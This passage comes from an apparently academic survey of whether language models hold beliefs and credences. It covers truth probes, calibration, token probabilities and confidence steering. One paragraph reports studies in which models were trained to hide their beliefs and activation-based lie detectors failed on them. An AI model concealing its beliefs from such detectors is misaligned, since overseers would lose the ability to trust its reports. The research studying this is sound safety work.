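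penalty = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as credences in a proposition and its negation should. A probe could make it zero by giving every text 0.5, so the second term rewards the probe for giving one of the two texts a number near 0. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe would not just detect which word came last.

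Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The probe therefore seemed able to detect what a model takes to be true even when its answers differ.

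However, other properties besides truth also flip under negation. Suppose Alice wrongly believes the statement "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*" rather than "Fincher directed *Fight Club*".

| What the probe detects | First statement | Second statement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsehood | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absence of the word "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
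| A credence of 0.6 in the first statement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

More pairs do not help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe with no penalty that detects the grouping. That probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question in one group, and the reverse for the other.

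Training also pushes the probe's outputs towards the extremes, however unsure the model may be, because a probe that reports 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of only 0.0001 (last row of the table). Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the method could at best find a model's outright beliefs. The Brier score does not have this effect, but calculating it requires knowing which statements are true.

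The proof shows that misleading probes exist, but not whether training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether film reviews were positive. In many runs, contrast-consistent search learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes classified the prompts by Alice's opinion. Since language models have to keep track of what people in a text believe, opinions are likely to be a common source of error for any method based on consistency.

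### Negated and unfamiliar statements

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested both methods on LLaMA 30b. They first trained classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's on statements with few negations, then tried them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In the model's last layer, accuracy was 82.6% on ordinary scientific facts and 40.8% on negated ones. A classifier that ignored "not" would have been right about 17% of the time on the negated facts, so these classifiers did respond to it, but not as a marker of truth should.

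When the researchers added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to 52.6%. It was 60.1% in the best layer they tried.

Contrast-consistent search did no better on simple statements paired with their negations. The probes had almost no penalty, but their accuracy was between 50.2% and 56.8%. The lowest possible score on this test is 50%, because the researchers choose afterwards which output counts as "true". In two of the three layers, the probes' average outputs were 0.968 and 0.990 for statements without a negation, and 0.035 and 0.012 for those with one. These probes had learned to detect "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

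The model may still have had a marker of truth despite these failures, because the probes could have fit the training labels by tracking any other property that matched them. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would match the labels equally well, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and commonly believed. Researchers can easily add negations to a training set, but separating truth from general acceptance is much harder, because most statements that people can label with confidence are generally accepted.

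*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied probes to transformed versions of statements, using for each probe the layer that had worked best on the originals. It concludes that the representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

### Pushing a statement towards "true"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements and a simpler probe. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and treated the resulting vector as a direction of truth. Some of their training sets also included negated statements. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words, where information about numbers would not help.

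The researchers then tested whether the models used this direction. They prompted each model with examples of Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. When the new translation was false, they added the vector to the model's activations at the end of the statement. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the vector raises the difference for false statements to 0.59, it has closed 1.19 of a gap of 1.4, or 85%.

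In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the vector derived from statements about cities and their negations to false statements closed 85% of the gap, and subtracting it from true statements closed 97% in the opposite direction. Logistic regression, a standard method for training probes, produced directions that classified the translations about as accurately but closed only 33% and 52%, respectively. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses what the probe has found.

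The direction might mark probable text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training another probe on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe did worse than chance on statements where the probable ending is false. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. So the truth probes had detected more than how probable the text was.

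But the plausibility vector also worked surprisingly well as an intervention, closing 70% of the gap for false statements and 54% for true ones. This is probably because the researchers tested the interventions only on Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Testing them on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would be more informative. So far, there is stronger evidence that these models encode something close to truth than that they use it.

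### Adding a third class

These probes all have to label every statement true or false, including statements about places the model has never come across. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third class, "neither", and tested it on 16 open models. For examples of the third class, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, even when the researchers gave them a way to abstain. The new probe was more accurate and worked better on subjects other than those it was trained on.

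It also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. A measure of how many independent directions the two span averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 would mean they are perpendicular. A model might therefore have little support for either a claim or its negation. Support of 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other would break the rule that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, although some alternatives to probability that philosophers have proposed would allow it.

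"Neither" may not mean uncertainty. Ignorance about a city does not imply a credence near 0.5. Someone who has never heard of Bissau should still be almost sure that it is not in a country picked at random, since there are nearly 200 countries. The probe could also be detecting unfamiliar words, because all the examples of the third class contain invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers need to check the result with more natural examples.

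To test each direction, they pushed the activations along it at a point such as "The city of Riga is in". As a control, they compared the effect on the right word, "Latvia", with the effect on a random word of the same length, so a direction that raised the probability of both equally would not count. The direction from the new probe moved the right word by 0.44 standard deviations more than the random one, compared with 0.16 for the simple difference of averages. A two-way probe that was less accurate on new subjects scored 0.41, so again a probe's accuracy did not track its direction's influence on the output.

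Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, applied the three-class probe to 12 models to measure how stable their support is for claims that the probe classifies as true. A model's support for "Oslo is in Norway" could be strong but fragile if the model has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". For each claim *P*, the researchers probed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *x* was any other statement that the probe had not classified as false. The stability of *P* is the share of these sentences whose "true" score stays above a threshold. Average stability was typically 0.88 for claims about cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for medicines.

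The measure predicts some behaviour. The researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation and compared claims that had started with similar scores. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable claims moved more. This is evidence that the scores reflect more than the workings of the probe. The same claims also tended to be unexpectedly fragile across models, but that could be because the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for all of them.

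Dies and colleagues also found that the scores were close to coherent. A typical adjustment of 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, was enough to make them fully coherent. Some of this coherence may come from the probe, because the researchers trained it on conditional sentences whose labels already followed the logic they were testing.

The standard of coherence is also unusual because it does not allow "Given *x*, *P*" to have a higher "true" score than *P* alone. The conditional counts as true only if *P* is true. But evidence often ought to raise a credence, as the magazine article about Fincher should raise it from 0.75 to 0.92. The main stability score therefore measures how well a claim holds up alongside others, and does little to measure whether a model responds correctly to evidence in the claim's favour.

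### Four requirements

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements. Accuracy requires the state to be right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires it to behave logically under negation, "and" and "or", and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the state as a believer would on a belief.

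| Study | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | 71% to 83% | Poor on negations in a later test | Uneven across topics | Not tested |
| Burns and colleagues | 71%, but near chance on simple facts in a later test | Required by the method, though other features meet it too | Some transfer between tasks | Not tested |
| Marks and Tegmark | Over 95% in some tests on new subjects | Better after training on negations | Directions sometimes differ | Changes TRUE and FALSE labels |
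| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Better than two-way probes | "True" and "false" are not opposites | Best of the probes compared | Changes the next word |
| Dies and colleagues | Same probe | Close, by an unusual standard | Varies by subject | Predicts behaviour, without an intervention |

For a realist, uniformity is the least essential of the four requirements, because a network could store its beliefs about different subjects in different ways and still have them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since researchers cannot read a state if they have to find a new method for every sentence. What counts as uniform may also change as methods improve. Herrmann and Levinstein count one result from LLaMA-2-13B as weak evidence against uniformity. In a middle layer, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is almost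 perpendicular to the one that works for their negations, although the two line up in later layers.

Use is more important, and the experiments have barely tested it. An intervention that makes a model write TRUE instead of FALSE changes what the model outputs about a statement, but a state that controls only such outputs need not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a stricter test, in which a model is asked what to take out in the rain and recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state has affected a decision even though nobody asked whether the sentence was true.

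Probes can also be tested on models that say what they do not believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide beliefs that could still be verified from their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had been prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and it did better partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and found that many also fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. What these probes detect therefore does not reliably match a model's beliefs when the model says something else.

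### Why a believer must be allowed to be wrong

Accuracy is an awkward requirement for beliefs because beliefs can be false. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 10 of 100 statements. A probe that reported its beliefs perfectly would match the truth 90 times, so a probe that matched the truth 95 times would have to misreport at least five of them. Training the probe on truth labels makes this problem worse. If the model wrongly treats "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as true, the label is still "false", so training penalises the probe for reporting the model's belief correctly.

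Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled questions that the model is very likely to have learned about. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about things like whether it is raining, which makes it possible to connect words with the world. The interpreter works out only later where the speaker is wrong about subjects like economics. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this starting assumption the principle of charity.

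They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. This would be fairer to a model that learned from misleading text, but it is hard to know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. They also think true beliefs do more to explain why a model performs well.

This restriction makes the test easier to pass and less informative. On settled questions, the truth, the model's belief and common opinion nearly always agree, so a probe that succeeds on them could be detecting any of the three. The model's errors can show which one the probe detects. If a model makes a false claim, the probe classifies the claim as true, and an intervention on that state corrects both the claim and the conclusions the model draws from it, the model probably had a false belief. This is the test proposed earlier for illegal moves in Othello. Researchers can also create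 errors by training models to accept invented facts.

### What an output of 0.8 could mean

Even a probe that met all four requirements for outright beliefs might not measure credences. Most probes add up weighted activations and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose such a probe's total for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is 1.39, which converts to 0.80. If we doubled every total, the probe would sort statements exactly as before, but its output for this statement would be 0.94. We therefore can't use how well the probe sorts statements to determine which number is right.

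Researchers can calibrate a probe so that 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. This gives the score a clear meaning, but it may measure how reliable the activations are as evidence for an observer rather than how confident the network is. For example, a network might have an all-or-nothing marker that is on for every statement it treats as true. If 80% of those statements were true, a calibrated probe would output 0.8 whenever the marker was on, even though nothing in the network represented a degree of confidence. Probes for whether a model's own answer is right have the same problem.

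Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe output of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones in that part of the activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes the opposite and invests his own money accordingly. A probe is similarly trained to make good predictions from whatever information the activations contain. Its training doesn't penalize the language model for the probe's errors, and the model may use the same activations quite differently.

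The activations could even belong to another kind of attitude. Keeling and Street observed that a probe could read the truth from a model's desires if these happened to match the facts. A more ordinary possibility for chatbots is that post-training could produce a state that marks sentences as good things to say, since human raters reward true statements. This state would correlate with truth and affect whether the model writes TRUE, but it would be closer to a preference about what to say than to a belief about films.

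### Controls that could tell these apart

A control task tests how much a probe could have learned by itself. For example, researchers could give each city an arbitrary label, keep that label in every sentence about the city, and train the probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on true and false, its accuracy on true and false is little evidence of how the network organises truth. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT served a similar purpose, as did the comparisons with untrained networks in earlier experiments.

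Common misconceptions can help show whether a probe tracks truth or popular opinion, but the results are hard to interpret. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this is not clearly true. If a probe scores the claim at 0.9, the probe may be tracking what people say, or the model may share the misconception. A prompt that supplies both the facts and the opinion avoids this difficulty. For example, it could describe a bridge that collapsed this morning in a town where everyone still thinks the bridge is open. A probe that tracks truth should give "The bridge is open" a low score, while one that tracks opinion should give it a high score.

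Researchers could test whether a state comes in degrees by varying the strength of the evidence. For example, a prompt could present a claim with a starting probability of 0.5, then add affirming reports from independent witnesses, each four times as likely to affirm the claim if it is true as if it is false. The ideal credence rises to 0.80 after one witness, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. An all-or-nothing marker would jump at some point rather than rise gradually. Researchers could also have the same witness repeat a report, which should not change a credence but would raise a state that only registered how often the prompt affirms the claim.

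The most demanding control would change the state and check whether decisions change by the right amount. Suppose a user asks for advice on two tickets. One costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film, and the other costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if he did not. If the model's credence is 0.8 and its goal is to make the user money, it should recommend only the first ticket. If an intervention lowers the credence to 0.6, the first ticket is worth 60 cents and the second 40, so the model should switch to the second. A vector that made the model more agreeable would lead it to recommend both tickets, and one that made it more cautious would lead it to recommend neither. A weaker desire for the claim to be true would not change either ticket's expected return.

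The question has to be about advice because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers could also look at whether the model's hedging changes, for example from "almost certainly" to "probably". In either case they would need to compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length and check that unrelated claims stay the same.

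Researchers would also have to be careful about how far they move the model's activations. In the experiment with lists of numbers, moving Llama's activations in a straight line changed the spread of its predictions as well as the centre, so adding a truth vector could have similar side effects. A safer method would be to copy the activations from a prompt with two witnesses into a prompt with one. If the state is a credence, the highest price the model recommends paying for the first ticket should then rise from about 80 cents to about 94.

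## Stated confidence, token probabilities and calibration

Most researchers who ascribe confidence to a language model infer it from the model's answers to questions, without examining its activations. Keeling and Street describe three ways to find out how confident a model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The first is to ask for a percentage, which the model might give as "75%". The second is to ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher 95 times, its confidence is supposedly about 95%. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence is supposedly about 40%. The third is to ask whether the claim is true or false and read off the probability of the token "True".

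These methods often give different results, though their results should agree if they all measured the same credence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence calculated from token probabilities.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models, and that models plausibly have credences. They also argue that, even if models have credences, the methods used to measure them may not track them.

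They point to researchers' wish to build honest models. They also argue that "the model is 75% confident" generally can't be shorthand for a statement about which token comes next, because researchers describe models as confident in claims about films or medicine as well as claims about text.

Keeling and Street base their case for credences in language models on inference to the best explanation. For example, GPT-4 could find its way around a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might GPT-4's use of statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street set aside what models report about themselves, because a model trained to imitate human writing would probably talk about its confidence whether or not it had any.

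Their doubts about measurement depend on the details of each method. A single stated percentage is a random draw, so it can't be a direct reading of a credence. Counting many answers removes most of the randomness, but the count depends on the user's software settings.

### How a user's setting changes the apparent confidence

The user's choice of temperature enters the softmax formula as *T*, which divides each token's logit *x*:

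probability of token *k* = e^(*x*ₖ / *T*) / sum over all tokens *i* of e^(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

Suppose the prompt asks who directed *Fight Club*, each name is a single token, and only three names have any real chance of coming next.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincher | 2 | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 | 54.60 / 62.99 = 0.87 |
| Tarantino | 1 | 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.24 | 7.39 / 62.99 = 0.12 |
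| Coppola | 0 | 1 / 11.11 = 0.09 | 1 / 62.99 = 0.02 |

A researcher who asks a hundred times will get "Fincher" about 67 times at one temperature and 87 times at the other, although the network computes the same logits at both. If the network has a credence about Fincher, the user's choice of temperature shouldn't change it.

Other settings have similar effects. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6 and a temperature of 1, that set contains only "Fincher", so the model would name him every time.

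Keeling and Street think this objection has a good reply. The temperature used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the weights to make the predictions accurate at that temperature. A researcher can use that temperature and sample from all tokens.

This reply works better for base models than for chatbots. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 before its token probabilities matched how often it was right. With only two possible answers, that turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75. The rescaled probabilities were also better predictors of when GPT-4o would decline to answer a question. So once post-training changes the weights, it is no longer obvious that a temperature of 1 reveals a model's confidence.

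Stated percentages depend much less on temperature. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied EF-8B, a small model post-trained to forecast events in the news. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.6, the share of forecasts that agreed with the model's most common answer, which the counting method treats as its confidence, fell from 66% to 30%. The model's average stated confidence stayed near 50%, and its accuracy stayed near 37%. The stated figure is more stable, as a credence should be, but it is too high.

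### From tokens to propositions

Even at the right temperature, token probabilities apply to words while credences apply to propositions, and Keeling and Street look for a rule that would connect the two. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure" and "Absolutely" combined, 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably", and 0.08 to irrelevant words such as "triangle".

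| Proposed rule for the credence | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores other ways to say yes |
| The total for all affirmative answers | 0.60 | Lets "triangle" count against the claim |
| The affirmative total divided by the total for affirmative and negative answers | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 | Ignores "Probably" |

The answer "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim, so Keeling and Street see no good reason to discard it along with "triangle". But it is hard to combine with the other answers, because the word expresses a degree of confidence and its probability is also supposed to measure a degree of confidence.

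Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence by the last rule in the table. They deliberately exclude hedged answers because a model should say "I'm certain" only if its credence is very high, and we can't check whether it meets that standard if its hedges help define its credence. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of "Probably".

Rewording is a harder problem. A model may give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers could average over many wordings, as they might with a person whose answers vary, but they would still need a reason to think the average reflects a credence. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their definition captures only "revealed" belief, and so fails for a model that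 lies.

A token probability can also be right for predicting a text but inaccurate as a credence about the world. Suppose that on a forum for people who think the Earth is flat, 95% of replies to "Is the Earth flat?" begin with "Yes". A base model continuing a thread from this forum should give "Yes" a probability of 0.95, because any other figure would have a higher expected training penalty. As a credence that the Earth is flat, 0.95 would have a Brier penalty of 0.90. The network might contain an accurate state about the shape of the Earth and predict "Yes" because of a separate state about who is writing. The rules in the table would give the same result whether or not it contained the accurate state.

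### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief because of the standard it has to meet. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but a belief that you are is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you a more confident cook.

In pretraining, the only standard for a network's states is whether they help to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues grant that some of these states may represent the world. They deny that such states are beliefs, because a false but simple model of the world would meet the standard if it predicted the text. By this reasoning, Othello-GPT's state for the square D4 could be false without being a false belief.

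They think a network can acquire the right standard in several ways. Human raters can reward truthful answers in post-training, although they can only reward what they believe is true. A camera can make the network's states respond to what is in front of the camera. Developers can also choose training text because it is true.

The argument seems to prove too much. Natural selection favours states that help an animal survive and reproduce, and it favours true ones only insofar as truth helps with that. If usefulness for prediction can't make a network's states beliefs, it is unclear why usefulness for survival should have made our ancestors' states beliefs.

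The view also makes belief depend on why developers chose the training text. Hofweber and colleagues say that true text can give a network the aim of truth only if it was selected for being true. Two teams could therefore choose the same text for different reasons and train networks with identical weights, and only one network would have beliefs. Someone who wants to know which internal states cause a model's behaviour has little reason to accept this distinction. The forum example still supports the weaker point that a number can be a credence about the Earth only if the shape of the Earth, and not just the text, determines whether it is accurate.

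### Why base models are calibrated

Much of the evidence researchers cite about models' confidence concerns calibration. They usually measure it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers and gets 40 right, and gives 60% to another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.05.

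In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could often estimate how likely their own answers were to be correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made them less so.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern for open-ended questions. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models did as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

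Keeling and Street objected that nobody could explain why the distribution of a model's answers should reflect its credences. Nakkiran and colleagues supply part of an explanation. Suppose a question has two possible answers. When a model gives one of them a probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The average training penalty is then −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. If the model lowered the probability to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should produce improvements like this if they are easy for the network to learn.

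To make this improvement, though, the network has to adjust the first word of its reply according to how likely it is to end up with each answer, so it needs information about its eventual answers before it starts to write. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The better an add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was.

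The same idea explains why base models lose their calibration on mathematics when they reason step by step. They can't foresee the result of the reasoning. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but they were underconfident because they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted.

This mechanism requires information about what the model will say, which need not include whether the answer is true. It also calibrates the model to the answers in its training text. Where those answers are mostly true, the model's confidence also matches the truth, but on the flat-Earth forum the same process would match its confidence to the forum's opinions.

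Good calibration also can't be a sign of belief in Hofweber and colleagues' sense. They think that base models generally have no beliefs and that post-training can supply them, yet base models are better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues examined three versions of one model and found that fine-tuning on example responses did little harm to calibration, while training on preferences between responses made it much worse. These findings don't contradict Hofweber and colleagues' view, because a model can have beliefs and still be overconfident.

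### What an accurate probe adds

Sarfati and colleagues compared EF-8B's stated confidence with a probe of its activations on 3,020 forecasts. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

The probe and the stated confidence separated correct forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, which counts against the idea that the model had better information than its stated confidence conveyed. The usual measure of this, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct forecast has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence.

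The probe's advantage therefore came from how it labelled the forecasts. Anyone with a record of EF-8B's past forecasts could replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 without looking inside the network. In a separate test on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues relabelled stated confidence in this way for a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

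In other models, probes find information about correctness in the activations that the models' stated confidence lacks. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence, and the advantage remained after the researchers removed cases in which the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found similar advantages in five open models.

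Even then, the calibration may come from the probe, which learns from its training labels how often a given pattern of activations goes with a right answer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) shows how much the probe's calibration depends on its training data. If a model answers nearly all the training questions correctly, the probe learns to assign high confidence and goes on doing so when the questions get hard. Hager and colleagues obtained better-calibrated probes by training them on a deliberately impaired copy of the model, then applying them to the original. The original model had not changed, so the better calibration can't have come from better credences.

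### What calibration shows

Calibration is a property of a whole set of numbers and outcomes, and it doesn't explain why a model gave any particular claim the number it did.

About 37% of EF-8B's forecasts are correct. A program that printed "37%" beside every one of them would have a calibration error of about zero, far better than the model or the probe. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because it would give correct and incorrect forecasts the same probability. The Brier score, unlike calibration error, penalises this. The program's average penalty would be 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, while giving 100% to every correct forecast and 0% to every incorrect one would bring the penalty to 0.

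Good discrimination would not show that a model has credences either, because the model could still be imitating a calibrated person. For example, it might have learned that people hedge about medieval dates and speak firmly about capital cities, and so state 60% for any medieval date and 99% for any capital. These figures might be calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even if no state inside the model represented how likely a particular date was to be right.

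If a system's figures are well calibrated and discriminate well between true and false claims, they carry information about which claims are true. To show that the figures come from a credence, researchers also need to know what produces them and what else depends on whatever produces them.

### Does confidence control whether a model answers?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

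The model's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant text. This is evidence against the simplest kind of imitation, in which a model only hedges on certain types of question.

The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Its earlier confidence and the threshold had about equally strong effects on whether it answered. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Either GPT-4o is more cautious than it was told to be, or the researchers' measure of its confidence differs from whatever it compares with the threshold.

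They ran a causal test on an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model clearly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it barely did, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting vector should not simply reflect whether an answer is right. Without intervention, the model declined 28.2% of the time. At the strongest settings, adding the vector reduced this to 7.0% and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%.

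Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that converts confidence into a decision. This division is less informative because they defined the vector by how far the model preferred answering to declining, so it might encode a general readiness to answer. Their measure of the change in confidence also includes the probability of the option to decline. Since the probabilities add up to 1, anything that makes declining less likely will tend to raise the measured confidence in the answers. The experiment shows that an internal state controls whether Gemma answers, but it is weaker evidence that this state is confidence in the answer.

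### Credence or readiness to commit

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models form a representation of confidence while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieve it when asked. A stated "75%" is therefore not simply made up on request. The representation also carries information that the token probabilities do not.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, changed such states directly. Adding a vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 18%. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the directions for stated confidence were very similar across five datasets, so this kind of state is fairly uniform across subjects.

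Miao and Ungar found that the direction in the model's activations for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the direction that best predicted whether the model would be right. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but does not use it. However, they found the predictive direction by training a probe on the model's record of right and wrong answers. The probe might detect features of hard questions, such as long calculations, even if those features do not make the model less confident. The study therefore found one state that controls the model's stated confidence and another that tracks its accuracy, whereas a single credence should do both.

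Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence might reflect its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In the experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

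Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. If so, it is closer to an intention than to a credence. An intention to stand by an answer is fulfilled if the model stands by it, and the intention isn't inaccurate if the answer is wrong.

Realists can reply that a mistaken credence could produce much the same pattern. Someone who overrates their knowledge of rivers will be too confident about rivers and stand by too many wrong answers. Their excess confidence predicts their decisions and is unrelated to whether their answers are true, but it is still confidence that those answers are right.

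A model's stated confidence can also affect what it does next. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that the confidence models state in the middle of a solution rarely reflects their errors. The researchers cut solutions off just after an error, inserted a confidence of 95%, 50% or 10%, and had the models continue, and the models responded to the inserted figures. This shows that models use confidence written in the text, but it is poor evidence of an internal credence, because a model might respond in the same way to anybody's written doubts.

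### Evidence that would favour a credence

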